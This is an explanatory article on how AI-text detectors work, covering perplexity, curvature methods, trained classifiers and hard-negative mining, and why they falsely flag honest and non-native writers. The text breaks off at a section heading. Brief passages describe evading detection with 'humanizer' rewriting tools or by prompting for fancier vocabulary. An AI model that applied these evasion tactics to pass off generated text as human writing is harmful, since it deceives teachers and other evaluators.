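# How AI detectors come to penalize honest and competent work

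## What it means for a detector to punish honest work

An AI text detector is a program that scores how likely a text is to be AI-generated, meaning written by a large language model like those behind ChatGPT. Detectors spread quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Universities use them to check student essays. Others use them to check whether a real customer wrote a product review or whether applicants wrote their own personal statements.

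Detectors miss some AI-generated texts and flag some texts that a person wrote without any help. At a university, a flag on an honest student's essay can start a disciplinary case. Some students in these cases seem to come under suspicion for qualities that a teacher would ordinarily praise, such as clean grammar, an orderly argument or a sudden improvement.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

The usual detector takes in only the finished text, without drafts, notes or information about the writer. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, describe the common design. The detector gives the text a score between 0 and 1, and a higher score means that the text is more likely to be AI-generated. Either the vendor or the institution chooses a threshold, and the detector flags any text that scores above it as AI-generated.

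It is tempting to read the score as a probability, so that 0.98 would mean a 98% chance that a machine wrote the essay. It may mean nothing of the kind. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, lists other things that "98% AI-generated" on an instructor's screen could stand for: the share of sentences that look AI-like, a percentile within some reference collection, or a raw model score that the vendor has rescaled to look like a percentage. Jabarian and Imas supply a striking example of how loosely scores and probabilities connect. For each detector they worked out the threshold that best separated human from AI passages. For Pangram, a commercial detector, it came to about 0.002 on restaurant reviews and 1.0 on excerpts from novels. A score of 0.5 would have earned a flag in one genre and a pass in the other. (Pangram separated the two groups so cleanly that many other thresholds would have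 worked about as well, but that is one more reason not to take the number at face value.)

Error rates are easier to understand with whole numbers. In this invented example, a teacher runs 100 essays through a detector. Students wrote 80 of them, and a language model wrote the other 20.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| AI-generated | 18 | 2 | 20 |
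| Total | 22 | 78 | 100 |

The *base rate* is the share of AI-generated texts among all the texts the teacher checks, here 20 in 100, or 20%. The *false positive rate* is the share of human-written texts the detector flags, here 4 in 80, or 5%. The *false negative rate* is the share of AI-generated texts the detector does not flag, here 2 in 20, or 10%.

The teacher most wants a different figure, the probability that a flagged essay is AI-generated, or Pr(AI-generated | flag). The false positive rate is the probability that a human-written essay is flagged, or Pr(flag | human-written). In the table, 4 of the 22 flagged essays were written by honest students, so about 18% of the flags were wrong even though the false positive rate was only 5%. People often quote one of these percentages in place of the other.

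Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the teacher raises it, false flags might fall from four to one while missed essays rise from two to six. No setting is correct in itself, and Jabarian and Imas treat the choice as a matter of policy. They would set the threshold high where a false accusation does more harm than a missed case, and low where the reverse holds. Jisc (2025), which advises British colleges and universities on technology, clearly favors caution in education. Many false flags are acceptable in a tool for spotting AI-generated social media posts because little is at stake, whereas a student who faces a misconduct charge has a great deal to lose.

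Measured false positive rates range from almost zero to well over 50%. Jabarian and Imas tested detectors on passages people wrote before 2020. Three commercial products wrongly flagged between 0% and 2.4% of them, depending on the genre, and mostly 1% or less. An older open-source detector wrongly flagged between 31% and 78%. The claim that AI detectors are unreliable is therefore too general to be much use in 2026. Jisc advises anyone who hears that a piece of work has been through a detector to ask which one.

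Writing that is partly human and partly AI-generated complicates all of these rates. Schnell describes one writer who drafts alone and asks an AI system to fix the grammar, another who takes an outline from the system but writes every sentence, and a third who supplies the argument, receives a machine draft and then rebuilds each paragraph. Someone has to decide whether any of these counts as AI-generated before anyone can calculate an error rate, and that decision can change the rate substantially. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) used essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed, so practically any AI verdict on them had to be false. Two leading detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, produced very few false flags when only a plain "AI" label counted. When the researchers also counted GPTZero's "mixed" label and accepted its less confident verdicts,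 its false positive rate on the same essays rose about tenfold.

### Why a flag differs from a plagiarism match

AI detection only superficially resembles the plagiarism software that universities already had when ChatGPT arrived. Plagiarism software compares a submission with a store of existing texts and displays matching passages next to their sources. Goldbach, who spent a decade building such tools, recalls in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (2026) that the evidence held up in a hearing because everyone could see the source and its date. A match does not prove guilt, since the student may have quoted the passage properly or used a stock phrase, but the student can compare the two passages and point this out.

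A language model produces new wording each time someone asks it for an essay, so there is no original to compare with the submission. A detector's flag is based on the general character of the prose, and neither the teacher nor the student can check it against a source. Goldbach now runs a company that sells software for documenting the writing process, and so has a commercial reason to stress the weakness of detectors. Peter Scarfe, a psychologist at the University of Reading who has no such product to sell, drew the same contrast with plagiarism in a Guardian investigation of June 2025, archived as News Sniffer's *Revealed*.

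Turnitin, the best-known supplier of plagiarism software to universities, also sells an AI detector, and the two are easy to confuse because both produce a percentage. Turnitin's *AI writing detection in the new enhanced Similarity Report view* states that the AI percentage is independent of the similarity score, that the model may misidentify human writing, and that nobody should take action against a student on that basis alone. A busy lecturer who has worked with similarity scores for years could still easily treat the AI percentage the same way.

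Text-matching software missed some kinds of cheating long before generative AI. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) cites older research by Lancaster and Clarke on contract cheating, in which a student pays someone else to write the assignment. A bought essay is original, so the software finds no match. Generative AI has made original, untraceable text cheap and instant to produce, and detectors are an attempt to identify it by style.

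Style alone cannot establish that a student broke the rules. Schnell sets out the steps between a score and a charge: the text resembles AI output, so an AI system produced it, so this student used the system, so this student broke the rules. Each inference needs its own evidence. A student might have used an AI tool that the course permits, in which case the first three statements would be true and the last one false. A detector can help with the early steps at most. When an institution treats the score as evidence for all of them, the student has to prove that something did not happen. Mondaq's *AI and plagiarism in higher education* summarises the case of Orion Newby, an undergraduate at Adelphi University in New York, who was in roughly this position before suing over a misconduct finding that followed a Turnitin score of 100%.

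### Polished, predictable, or better than expected

"People with good literacy skills often get accused of AI," one British undergraduate complained in a poll of 1,054 students that Stephenson and Armstrong (2026) report in *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*, published for the Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank. The complaint is common, but "good literacy skills" covers several qualities that need to be distinguished, because detectors and human readers respond to them differently.

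*Polished* prose is fluent and free of errors. Here is an invented example:

> The ferry sulked at its mooring all week, and by Friday even the gulls had lost interest.

Nothing in the sentence needs correcting. Yet few readers, and few language models, would have guessed "sulked", or seen the gulls coming.

*Predictable* prose is prose in which each word is easy to guess from the words before it. Imagine a student who began learning English at sixteen:

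> Education is very important for every people. It can help us to get a good job and to have a good life.

A teacher would correct "every people", so the passage is not polished. It is highly predictable all the same, since the writer has stayed with common words and safe constructions. Schnell mentions other routes to the same result: technical fields encourage standard formulations, and a careful writer may strike out the odd word choices that would have surprised a model. Predictability can therefore come from limited English or from discipline, and the text alone may not reveal which. (Plenty of prose is both polished and predictable, of course. "Close the valve before you open the tank" is an example, and nobody would want it otherwise.)

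Work that is *better than expected* is different in kind, because the quality depends on who is judging. Suppose that a student who nearly failed chemistry last term writes this under a graph:

> dip at 40 degrees isnt real, flask was wet. dried it + ran it twice more, no dip

The note is scruffy and not especially predictable. The thinking might startle the tutor, because the student suspected an artefact, found a cause and tested it. The tutor would accept the same lines without comment if they had the name of the best student in the class on them. This kind of suspicion depends on expectations about the author, so it comes from people and not from a detector that receives only the text.

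There is solid evidence that detectors, at least the early ones, have punished predictable prose. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026) recounts that seven detectors tested by researchers in 2023 wrongly flagged an average of 61% of a set of essays by non-native writers. The evidence that detectors in general punish polish is much weaker. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) compared academic manuscripts before and after professional editing, which changes the language but not the author or the content. Across 13 detectors, the same edits raised the scores from some and lowered the scores from others. An honest writer who pays for an editor may therefore look more like a machine to one university and less like one to another.

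### Who bears the cost

When does a sign of good or careful work raise suspicion, and who bears the cost?

The harm depends partly on how much work is checked. Jisc imagines a university with 20,000 students, each taking eight modules a year with three assessments per module, for a total of 480,000 pieces of work. If the university checked them all, a false positive rate of 1% would produce about 4,800 false flags a year. That is an upper figure because it assumes that students wrote every piece themselves, but even half as many would mean thousands of uncomfortable conversations.

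Far fewer students take a grievance to the OIA, the ombudsman for student complaints in England and Wales. Its *Casework note* states that almost all of the complaints it receives about AI come from students who have been through a misconduct procedure, and that the number remains low. This might mean that universities discard most false flags early, or that few accused students have the stamina for a formal complaint, and the count alone doesn't show which.

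Detectors can also harm students who are never flagged. In Stephenson and Armstrong's survey, 42% said that the risk of an accusation made them less likely to use AI for their studies, down from 53% a year earlier. Some of that is intended deterrence. It is harder to see the experience of two other respondents that way. One had never used AI for an assignment but still described "constant worry" about a flag, and another avoided certain words in essays for fear of how they would look. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* notes that in British surveys women report more worry about false accusations than men do.

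Detectors can also flag people who follow the rules and miss people who break them. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) argues that people who use AI legitimately, for example to translate or tidy up their own ideas, risk being flagged, while a determined cheat can run a fully AI-generated essay through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to get past detectors. How far this still holds depends on the detector. Jabarian and Imas tested one humanizer, StealthGPT, and found that Pangram still caught nearly all of the AI text, while GPTZero and a third commercial detector, OriginalityAI, did less well.

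AI cheating is too common for universities to avoid these problems by no longer looking for it. In Stephenson and Armstrong's survey, 94% of undergraduates had used generative AI to help with assessed work. Much of that help is permitted, but 12% had put AI-generated text directly into an assignment, up from 3% two years before. In a YouGov poll reported in Times Higher Education's *Quarter of students ‘believe AI-assisted work will go undetected’* (2025), one in seven students admitted to having submitted work that AI had partly or entirely produced, and others may not have admitted it. The Guardian investigation counted almost 7,000 proven cases at British universities in 2023–24, which Scarfe thought were a small fraction of the total.

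Scarfe had reason to think so, because he and his colleagues at Reading had slipped AI-generated submissions into the marking pile of a psychology degree without warning the markers. As Jisc recounts, 94% went unnoticed, and on average the submissions earned grades just over half a degree class higher than those of real students. Missed cases therefore harm honest students. When students compete for jobs or postgraduate places, someone who did the work can rank below someone who did not, and several respondents to the 2026 survey said this about their own courses. *Making AI work for students* (2026), from the Office for Students, England's higher education regulator, warns that if students can complete unsupervised assignments to a high standard with AI, degrees will lose credibility over time and everyone will have less reason to learn the material.

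Honest students benefit from a low false negative rate as well as a low false positive rate, but for any given detector, adjusting the threshold to lower one raises the other. Chopra (2026) reported in *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* that many American universities have been turning away from detectors even as large-scale cheating gets easier. That removes one source of false accusations, but unless the university also redesigns its assessments, lecturers have to identify AI text by eye. Jisc concluded that the best detectors are better than most people at spotting AI text and wrongly flag far fewer honest writers.

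## How a detector turns text into a score

Detectors belong to two main families. A predictability detector runs the finished text through a language model and measures how easy each word was to guess. A trained classifier learns from labelled examples of human and AI text, and its developers do not specify in advance which features count. The two families wrongly flag different kinds of honest writing. A product can switch families without changing its name, as GPTZero did in 2023.

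### Perplexity and burstiness

A language model produces text one word at a time (strictly, one token, which is a word or a fragment of a word). At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next word, given all the words before it, and then draws one, usually one of the more probable ones. A detector takes an existing text and looks up the probability the model assigns to each word in it.

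Emi (2025), in *Why Perplexity and Burstiness Fail to Detect AI*, illustrates this with a sentence about eating a bowl of something for lunch. The word "soup" would have a high probability at the end of it, and "spiders" a very low one. Perplexity combines such probabilities into a single number for a whole text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(word | earlier words) )

Here N is the number of words, and p(word | earlier words) is the probability of each word given everything before it. Suppose the words in a four-word passage have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their natural logarithms are about −0.69, −1.39, −0.69 and −1.39, which average −1.04. Reversing the sign and taking the exponential gives a perplexity of about 2.8, which means the passage is about as hard to predict as if each word were chosen from 2.8 equally likely words. If the probabilities are 0.1, 0.05, 0.1 and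 0.05 instead, each word is one-fifth as likely and the perplexity is five times as high, about 14.1.

Detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of AI because of how models write. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Fast-DetectGPT* that a model trained on an enormous body of human writing leans toward statistically likely words, whereas a person chooses words to express a meaning in a particular situation. Early measurements were broadly consistent with this. In *Classification of Human- and AI-Generated Texts* (2023), many AI-generated texts had a perplexity of around 25, while human texts were closer to 50. The gap was much less useful when the AI had only rephrased a text.

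A perplexity cut-off set for one detector can't simply be reused for another. *AI vs. Human* (2023) classified scientific abstracts as AI-generated when their perplexity was below 2.6, but needed a cut-off of 4.6 for short encyclopedia-style descriptions. The method worked well on the abstracts and considerably less well on the descriptions. GPTZero's *How do I interpret burstiness or perplexity?* gives a guide value of 85 for the company's early detector, above which a text was more likely than not to come from a person. These figures can differ without contradicting each other because perplexity depends on the language model that measures it as well as on the text, and a word that is likely under one model may be unlikely under another. The makers of commercial models often keep the word probabilities private, so a detector usually has to measure the predictability of ChatGPT's text with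 a different, openly available model.

Early detectors commonly paired perplexity with burstiness, the variation in perplexity over a document. For example, the four sentences of one essay might have perplexities of 30, 32, 28 and 30, and those of another 10, 65, 15 and 30. Both essays average 30, but the standard deviation, one simple measure of burstiness, is about 1.4 for the first and 21.5 for the second. GPTZero's early detector would have treated the first essay as more AI-like, on the reasoning that a model applies the same rule to every word while people vary their sentences. Emi ran restaurant reviews through GPT-2, an old OpenAI model, and colored each word by its perplexity. Perplexity was uniformly low in the AI reviews and mostly low with occasional spikes in the human ones.

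Burstiness can help a human writer whose prose is mostly plain but occasionally surprising. It does little for the student from the previous section, who uses safe constructions in every sentence, or for a careful editor who cuts the one strange sentence from a report.

### What perplexity leaves out

Schnell explains the underlying fault with a thought experiment about two lotteries. One gives the probability that an AI system would produce a particular text x, written P_AI(x). The other gives the probability that a person would produce it, P_human(x). Someone who knew both could do no better than to score the text by the logarithm of their ratio:

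ideal score = log [ P_AI(x) / P_human(x) ]

A positive score is evidence that AI wrote the text, a negative score is evidence that a human did, and a score of zero is evidence for neither. The quantity inside the brackets is the likelihood ratio. The following example uses invented numbers for two phrases of equal length to show why both the numerator and the denominator matter.

| | Probability from an AI | Probability from a human | Likelihood ratio |
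|---|---|---|---|
| Stock opening of a cover letter | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| Odd phrase that AI systems overuse | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 | 100 |

The cover letter opening is no evidence of who wrote it, since people and machines are equally likely to use it. The odd phrase is strong evidence of AI. Yet a perplexity detector would rank the cover letter as more suspicious, because its wording is a hundred times more probable under the model. Raw perplexity uses only the AI column, so it works tolerably where human writing happens to be unpredictable but fails wherever people have good reason to write predictably.

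A detector can't calculate the ratio directly because nobody knows P_human, the distribution of human writing. Schnell points out that a mathematician proving a lemma, a schoolchild taking an exam and a novelist on the fifteenth revision hardly share one stable distribution. P_human depends on genre, age, education and first language, among other things. P_AI also varies with the model, the prompt and any later revision. A detector that works well on one pairing of human and AI writing may therefore do badly on another.

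Even the ideal score would make some mistakes. If half of the texts come from each source, the lowest error rate that any detector can reach is half the overlap between the two distributions:

lowest error rate = ½ Σ min{ P_AI(x), P_human(x) }

If human and machine text overlapped by 4%, the best possible detector would still be wrong about 2% of the time. Perfect detection would require that no text could have been written by either a person or a machine. A longer passage may give a detector more evidence, which is why Pangram, the company where Emi works, sets a minimum word count.

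This result does not mean that detection is hopeless, because the formula does not give the size of the overlap. Epoch AI, a research group, tested 500-word passages in 2026 and found that Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages and missed at most 2 of the 297 that AI models had written from a simple prompt. The overlap therefore appears to be small for ordinary prose of that length, but it grew when the models imitated a particular author, and both products then missed about a tenth of the AI passages. So the far worse record of perplexity detectors is due largely to their crude score and only partly to any mathematical limit.

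Perplexity detectors fail most clearly on famous texts. They have flagged the US Declaration of Independence as AI-generated. Emi explains that training adjusts a language model to make the texts in its training data as predictable as possible. The Declaration appears all over the web and in countless textbooks, always with the same wording, so a model can more or less memorize it. The model then gives every word a high probability, which makes the perplexity very low throughout. When Emi measured the Declaration with GPT-2, the most predictable part was the opening sentence, which other texts reproduce most often. Pangram lists the Bible and *Frankenstein* among the other texts flagged this way, and the blog post *Scanning for Pangram errors* mentions that the detector ZeroGPT flagged the Texas Declaration of Independence.

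Pangram sells a rival kind of detector, so it has an incentive to emphasize these cases, but the explanation follows directly from how language models learn and does not rest on the company's word. Emi notes that Wikipedia articles also have elevated false positive rates, for the same reason as the Declaration, and asks whether writers whose work enters a training set should expect more false flags in future.

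Memorized texts such as the Declaration of Independence are mainly of diagnostic interest, because few students will submit them as their own work. Formulaic writing is a more serious problem. A lab report, a safety notice or a legal clause can have low perplexity even if no model was trained on it, because the genre leaves the writer few choices.

### Attempts to correct for easy text

Researchers recognized early that the raw number was too crude, and several methods from 2023 and 2024 compare a text with something other than a fixed cut-off. *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compares it with slightly reworded versions of itself. The hypothesis was that almost any small change to an AI passage makes it less probable, because the model's original wording already has a high probability. A small change to a human passage could raise or lower its probability.

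The procedure has three steps:

1. A separate language model blanks out random two-word stretches, up to about 15% of the passage, and fills the gaps with new words. It repeats this to make around 100 variants.
2. The model under suspicion assigns a log probability to the original and to each variant.
3. The detector subtracts the variants' average from the original's value and divides by the spread of the variants. A large positive result means that the original stands well above its neighbors, and the detector flags it.

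Suppose an AI passage has a log probability of −100 and its variants average −112, a difference of 12. A human passage on an easy subject might also have a log probability of −100, so raw perplexity could not distinguish the two. But if the human passage's variants average −101, the difference is only 1, and the detector does not flag it. Mitchell and colleagues call the underlying property *curvature*. If height represents probability, the AI passage is near a hilltop, with lower ground on every side, and the human passage is on a slope.

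The DetectGPT paper tested the hypothesis on 500 news articles and on AI-generated continuations of the articles' opening words. For articles generated by GPT-NeoX, a fairly large model, DetectGPT reached an AUROC of 0.95, up from the previous best of 0.81. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text gets a more AI-like score than a randomly chosen human text, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In most of these experiments, the detector had access to the model that wrote the text, which a teacher checking an essay would not have.

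DetectGPT was also slow, since the model had to process each of those variants separately. Bao and colleagues replaced the rewrites with a comparison at each word. Fast-DetectGPT keeps the passage as it is and considers which other words the model might have put in each position. It then calculates

curvature = ( log p(passage) − average log p(alternatives) ) / spread of the alternatives

The result was typically around 3 for AI-generated passages and close to 0 for human ones. The method ran about 340 times faster than DetectGPT and was more accurate. When stand-in models scored text from ChatGPT and GPT-4, the method's AUROC was 0.93, compared with 0.72 for DetectGPT.

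A calculation for single words shows what the correction achieves. At one point in a sentence, the model gives one word a probability of 0.98 and its only alternative 0.02. At another point, it gives one word 0.3 and seven others 0.1 each. The writer picks the most probable word both times. By raw perplexity, the 0.98 word looks more machine-like. Fast-DetectGPT instead compares the log probability of each chosen word with the average for words sampled from the model at that point. The difference is about 0.08 for the first word and 0.77 for the second. A word that hardly anyone could have avoided therefore counts little against the writer, while choosing the most probable word when there were real alternatives counts roughly ten times as much each time.

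Binoculars, which Hans and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses two language models. It measures how surprising the text is to one of them and divides this by how surprising the two models' predictions are to each other. *GPTZero*, a 2026 technical report by Adam, Cui and colleagues from the company of that name, explains that the division is meant to allow for words that would be unlikely without a very specific prompt. If someone asks an AI system for a bedtime story about a tax auditor who keeps eels, the story will contain words that no model would have predicted without seeing the request. Its perplexity will be high, so a detector that uses perplexity alone may classify it as human. But two models that have not seen the request will also be worse at predicting each other's output at those points, which raises the denominator and partly offsets the high perplexity. In principle, the division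 should also help human writers whose subject is easy for any model to predict.

None of these methods supplies the missing probability that a human would write the text. Each compares figures that come from models, and this includes both terms of the ratio that Binoculars uses as its score. If a competent person and a machine would both choose the standard wording, the text can still sit at a peak where most changes make it less probable to the model. Memorized passages are an extreme case, since changing any word of the Declaration of Independence makes it much less probable. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, list DetectGPT among the methods that fail on texts from a model's training data.

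Patent claims are a good test of whether this matters for new writing. European patent law requires claims to be clear and concise, so a good drafter deliberately repeats the established term every time. *The Perplexity Trap* (Banerjee, 2026) compared 500 granted telecommunications patents with 500 AI-generated counterparts. On the claims, DetectGPT wrongly flagged 80.5% of the human texts, Binoculars 78.3% and Fast-DetectGPT 61.3%. The failure persisted when Banerjee replaced the small models, chosen to run on a consumer graphics card, with larger ones on a data-center machine. The detectors did no better in three other patent classes, where the average false positive rate was 84.6%.

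Park and colleagues reported almost the opposite for Binoculars, which flagged practically none of the academic manuscripts in their collection. The contrast is less informative than it looks, because they rescaled every detector's output, applied the same threshold of 0.5 without adjusting it for each method, and included no AI-generated texts for comparison. A detector that never flagged anything would have scored perfectly on their test. Banerjee's result is narrower, but it includes AI counterparts to the patents, and it shows that the corrections can fail in a genre where writers have a professional duty to be predictable.

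Predictability detectors have also become worse at catching AI text. Adam and colleagues tested several on writing by then-recent commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. With thresholds that allowed 1% false positives, Binoculars caught 42% of AI essays and Fast-DetectGPT caught 33%. On scientific abstracts, they caught 0% and about 4%, respectively. The report comes from a competitor, but its explanation is plausible. It says the open methods measured predictability with old models that no longer resemble the ones people use.

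Like the methods before it, *Luminol-AIDetect* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) replaces an absolute cut-off with a comparison, in this case between the perplexity of a text and that of a shuffled version. La Cava and Tagarelli report false positive rates up to 17 times lower than those of earlier methods in tests across 18 languages.

### How a trained classifier learns

A trained classifier is built from examples rather than a theory about how machines write. Its developers collect many texts whose origin they know, or think they know, and label each one "human" or "AI". A neural network turns each text into a long list of numbers and then into a score. At first the scores are nearly useless. After each batch of examples, the training program compares the scores with the labels and adjusts the network slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this until further adjustment stops helping.

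Pangram compares the result to a map on which texts in similar styles lie close together. Human texts tend to gather in some regions and AI texts in others, and the border between them is the *decision boundary*. The network places a new essay on the map and gives it a higher score the further it lies on the AI side. The threshold determines how far across the border a text must be before the detector flags it. GPTZero's website lets visitors drag such a line and watch the errors change. The company says it prioritizes avoiding false positives.

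Many early classifiers were versions of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that researchers could retrain for the task with a modest number of examples. OpenAI built one to recognize GPT-2 output. After ChatGPT came out, it also released a public classifier, which Emi and Spero describe as another RoBERTa-based model, and withdrew it in 2023 because its accuracy was too low. Much of the problem with such tools is their age. A classifier built for GPT-2 was trained to detect patterns in GPT-2's writing, and a polished essay from 2026 may have little in common with either the human or the machine text it was trained on.

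A classifier trained on plenty of plain, predictable human writing has to use something other than predictability to identify AI text. This is an advantage over perplexity, but it makes the choice of examples critical. If a developer trained a classifier on 10,000 human posts from a gaming forum and 10,000 AI-generated business reports, the network could label nearly all of them correctly by learning that complete sentences and formal vocabulary mean AI. It would also do very well in a test on more forum posts and more AI reports, but it would flag a business report written by a human accountant.

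The real cases are less crude but work the same way. Adam and colleagues give an example from a collection of scientific papers in which the human texts were entirely in lower case, with stray spaces around the punctuation, while the AI texts had normal capitals and spacing. In another collection, a human answer had misplaced spaces and a smiley, and the AI answer was more formal. Although nobody intended it, a network trained on those files without any cleaning could have learned to treat tidy typing as a sign of AI.

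Developers can clean up capitals and spacing fairly easily. Style is harder because human and AI writing do differ partly in style. Mikros (2025), in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, describes AI text as tending toward the statistical average of a model's training data, with more standardized grammar than human text. A classifier can legitimately use this difference. Whether it also penalizes people who write with very regular grammar depends on how many such writers its training data included and how their texts were labeled.

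Labels involve judgment too. GPTZero's developers created a separate class for text that a person wrote and an AI then polished. They discarded examples that the AI had changed so much that they might as well have been AI-generated, and examples it had changed so little that the detector might learn to count ordinary human writing as polished. Another developer could set these limits differently and get different verdicts on the same essay.

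### Learning from false flags

Emi and Spero describe Pangram's two-part solution to unrepresentative examples. First, they pair each human text in the training set with an AI-generated double, which they call a synthetic mirror. For a three-star restaurant review, they ask a language model for a three-star review of the same restaurant at about the same length. For a student essay, they ask it to suggest a title and then write an essay of similar length under that title. Sometimes they also supply the opening sentences so that the model continues in the writer's style. Topic and length then give the classifier almost no help, so it has to rely on something closer to the difference between a person and a machine doing the same job.

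The other part is hard-negative mining. A "negative" is a human text, and a "hard" negative is one that the classifier wrongly flags as AI-written. The developers had about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier, far too many to mirror in full. Adding more random documents stopped improving accuracy at around 40,000 examples per type of writing, and accuracy never rose above 98%, even with a million examples in total. Most texts were so easy to classify that the network learned nothing from seeing more of them.

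They therefore searched for the difficult ones:

1. Train a first classifier on about 360,000 human texts and mirrors.
2. Run it on the large pool of human documents. Every flag is a mistake, because all of these texts are human.
3. Take up to 10,000 of the wrongly flagged texts from each type of writing and generate an AI mirror for each.
4. Add the texts and their mirrors to the training set, retrain the classifier, and repeat for as long as it keeps improving.

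The mirrors keep the classifier from treating a whole genre as human. If the developers added only wrongly flagged sonnets, for instance, the classifier might learn that all sonnets are human and miss every AI-generated one. When each sonnet is paired with a mirror, the classifier has to distinguish a human sonnet from a very similar AI-generated one.

To measure the effect, Emi and Spero set aside about 4 million human documents that took no part in the mining.

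| Type of writing | False positive rate before mining | After mining |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 5.34% | 0.05% |
| Question-and-answer posts | 2.52% | 0.009% |
| Reviews | 1.81% | 0.02% |
| Scientific papers | 1.54% | 0.04% |
| All types, weighted | 2.29% | 0.02% |

A fall from 2.29% to 0.02% means that out of every 10,000 honest writers, about 2 would face a false flag instead of 229. The company measured these rates itself, using held-out documents from the same collections as its training data. For emails, a type of writing the developers left out of training as a test, the report gives a false positive rate of 0.00% in one place and 0.8% in another. Even the higher figure is well below the 6.6% before mining, which suggests that the classifier had learned something more general than a list of exceptions.

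The procedure can only correct mistakes that turn up in the pool. Emi and Spero had 15 million reviews to search but just 23,000 pieces of student writing, which was too few for mining, and they acknowledged that this probably limited the classifier's performance on student writing. If a style is missing from the pool, the classifier could keep falsely flagging it without anyone at the company noticing. GPTZero tries to fill such gaps by letting users dispute a verdict and grouping the disputed texts to find out which kinds of writing it handles badly, though this depends on people knowing that they can complain.

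The operator of a perplexity detector can choose another language model or move the threshold, but the detector has no training step in which a wrongly flagged essay could change how it scores the next one. Emi considers this the greatest weakness of the approach. That judgment suits Pangram's interests, but it is hard to dispute.

### What commercial products use, and what the score means

The leading commercial detectors of 2026 are trained classifiers. Turnitin uses one, and Pangram has used one from the start. In March 2026, Pangram also announced versions with downloadable weights. Epoch AI describes Originality.ai as a classifier trained on a large labelled collection of human and AI writing.

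GPTZero causes more confusion. In *Perplexity, burstiness, and statistical AI detection*, its founder, Tian, recalls releasing the first version in January 2023 and gaining half a million users in a week. The two measures in the title became the standard popular explanation of how detectors work. According to the company's support page, GPTZero dropped both in autumn 2023 and moved to a deep-learning classifier. Yet Epoch AI's 2026 account still describes it as relying on perplexity and burstiness, and another GPTZero page is less clear, describing a system that has moved "beyond just these two factors". The support page, updated in July 2026, and the technical report of the same year are better guides. Advice to students to vary their sentence lengths to satisfy GPTZero is therefore based on the retired version.

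GPTZero has also changed how it displays results. Adam and colleagues point out that when a detector sorts texts only into "human" and "AI", a result of 50% could mean either that it is certain half the text is AI-written or that it is 50% confident all of it is. GPTZero now reports separate figures for "human", "AI" and "mixed" to distinguish the amount of AI text from the confidence in the verdict. Before showing a result, it also changes low-confidence AI and mixed verdicts to "human", on the grounds that most users never set their own threshold and a false allegation can do real harm. The displayed score therefore includes a policy decision about which error is worse.

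The same adjustment was meant to bring the detector's stated confidence closer to how often it is right. On an internal benchmark of 27,000 samples, the average gap between the two narrowed only slightly, from 7.4 to 7.0 percentage points. Such a match holds only for a similar mixture of texts. Another of the company's internal test sets is 40% human, 40% AI and 20% mixed, and the essays from a particular seminar may be nothing like that. Schnell explains that turning evidence from a text into a probability also requires the base rate, the share of texts that are AI-generated. Suppose an AI is 19 times as likely as a human to produce the wording of an essay. If half of the essays in the pile are AI-generated, there is a 95% probability that this one is. If only one in twenty is, the probability for the same essay is 50%. Both figures are probabilities that an AI system generated the essay,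 not that the student cheated.

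## Why non-native writers were flagged, and whether they still are

People who write in a second language often keep to common words and safe constructions, and detectors that measure predictability tend to flag such writing. In 2023, researchers at Stanford University showed how severe this problem could be, and their result is still the main reason people believe that detectors discriminate against non-native writers. The result was probably right about the detectors they tested, but it is a poor guide to the ones universities use now.

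### The 2023 experiment

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven widely used detectors on two sets of essays. The first set was 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, written for the TOEFL, an English exam that many universities require of foreign applicants. The second, used for comparison, was 88 essays by American eighth-graders, aged 13 or 14, from a public collection.

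On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the TOEFL essays and about 5% of the American essays. Times Higher Education's *AI text detectors ‘biased against non-native English speakers’* reported the first figure to British universities that July. (An earlier version of the paper gives 61.2%, and the other figures here come from that version.) The seven detectors unanimously flagged 18 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and at least one detector flagged 89.

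The 18 essays that every detector flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the rest, which suggested that vocabulary was the cause. To test this, the researchers asked ChatGPT to improve the word choices in the TOEFL essays so that they sounded more like a native speaker's. The average false positive rate fell from 61.2% to 11.8%, and the number of essays flagged by all seven detectors fell from 18 to one. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays as if a non-native speaker had written them, their false positive rate rose from 5.2% to 56.7%.

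Emi (2025), in *How accurate is Pangram AI Detection on ESL?*, objects that the researchers kept counting essays as human after an AI system had reworked them. This is a fair point about the American essays, where ChatGPT's own wording may have caused some of the new flags. But it doesn't explain why the detectors flagged far fewer of the TOEFL essays, which also contained more machine-chosen words than before. Both changes make sense if the detectors treat richer vocabulary as a sign of human writing.

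So these detectors penalized writing for its narrow range of words rather than for how skilled it was. They flagged adults who could argue a case in a foreign language far more often than 13-year-old native speakers. Liang and colleagues also looked at 1,574 papers accepted by a machine-learning conference whose submission deadline fell before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in non-English-speaking countries had lower perplexity than those from English-speaking countries, even among papers with similar review ratings. The statistical evidence was modest (p = 0.033), and the researchers measured only perplexity, not how often detectors flagged the abstracts. Still, the result suggests that researchers can write more predictable English than their peers and do work that reviewers rate just as highly.

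The same weakness let AI text through. ChatGPT wrote 31 college admissions essays, and when the researchers told it to rewrite them in more literary language, the detection rate fell from 100% to 13%. An applicant who cheated and asked for fancier words was therefore less likely to be flagged than an honest applicant who wrote plainly.

### Was it the language or the exam?

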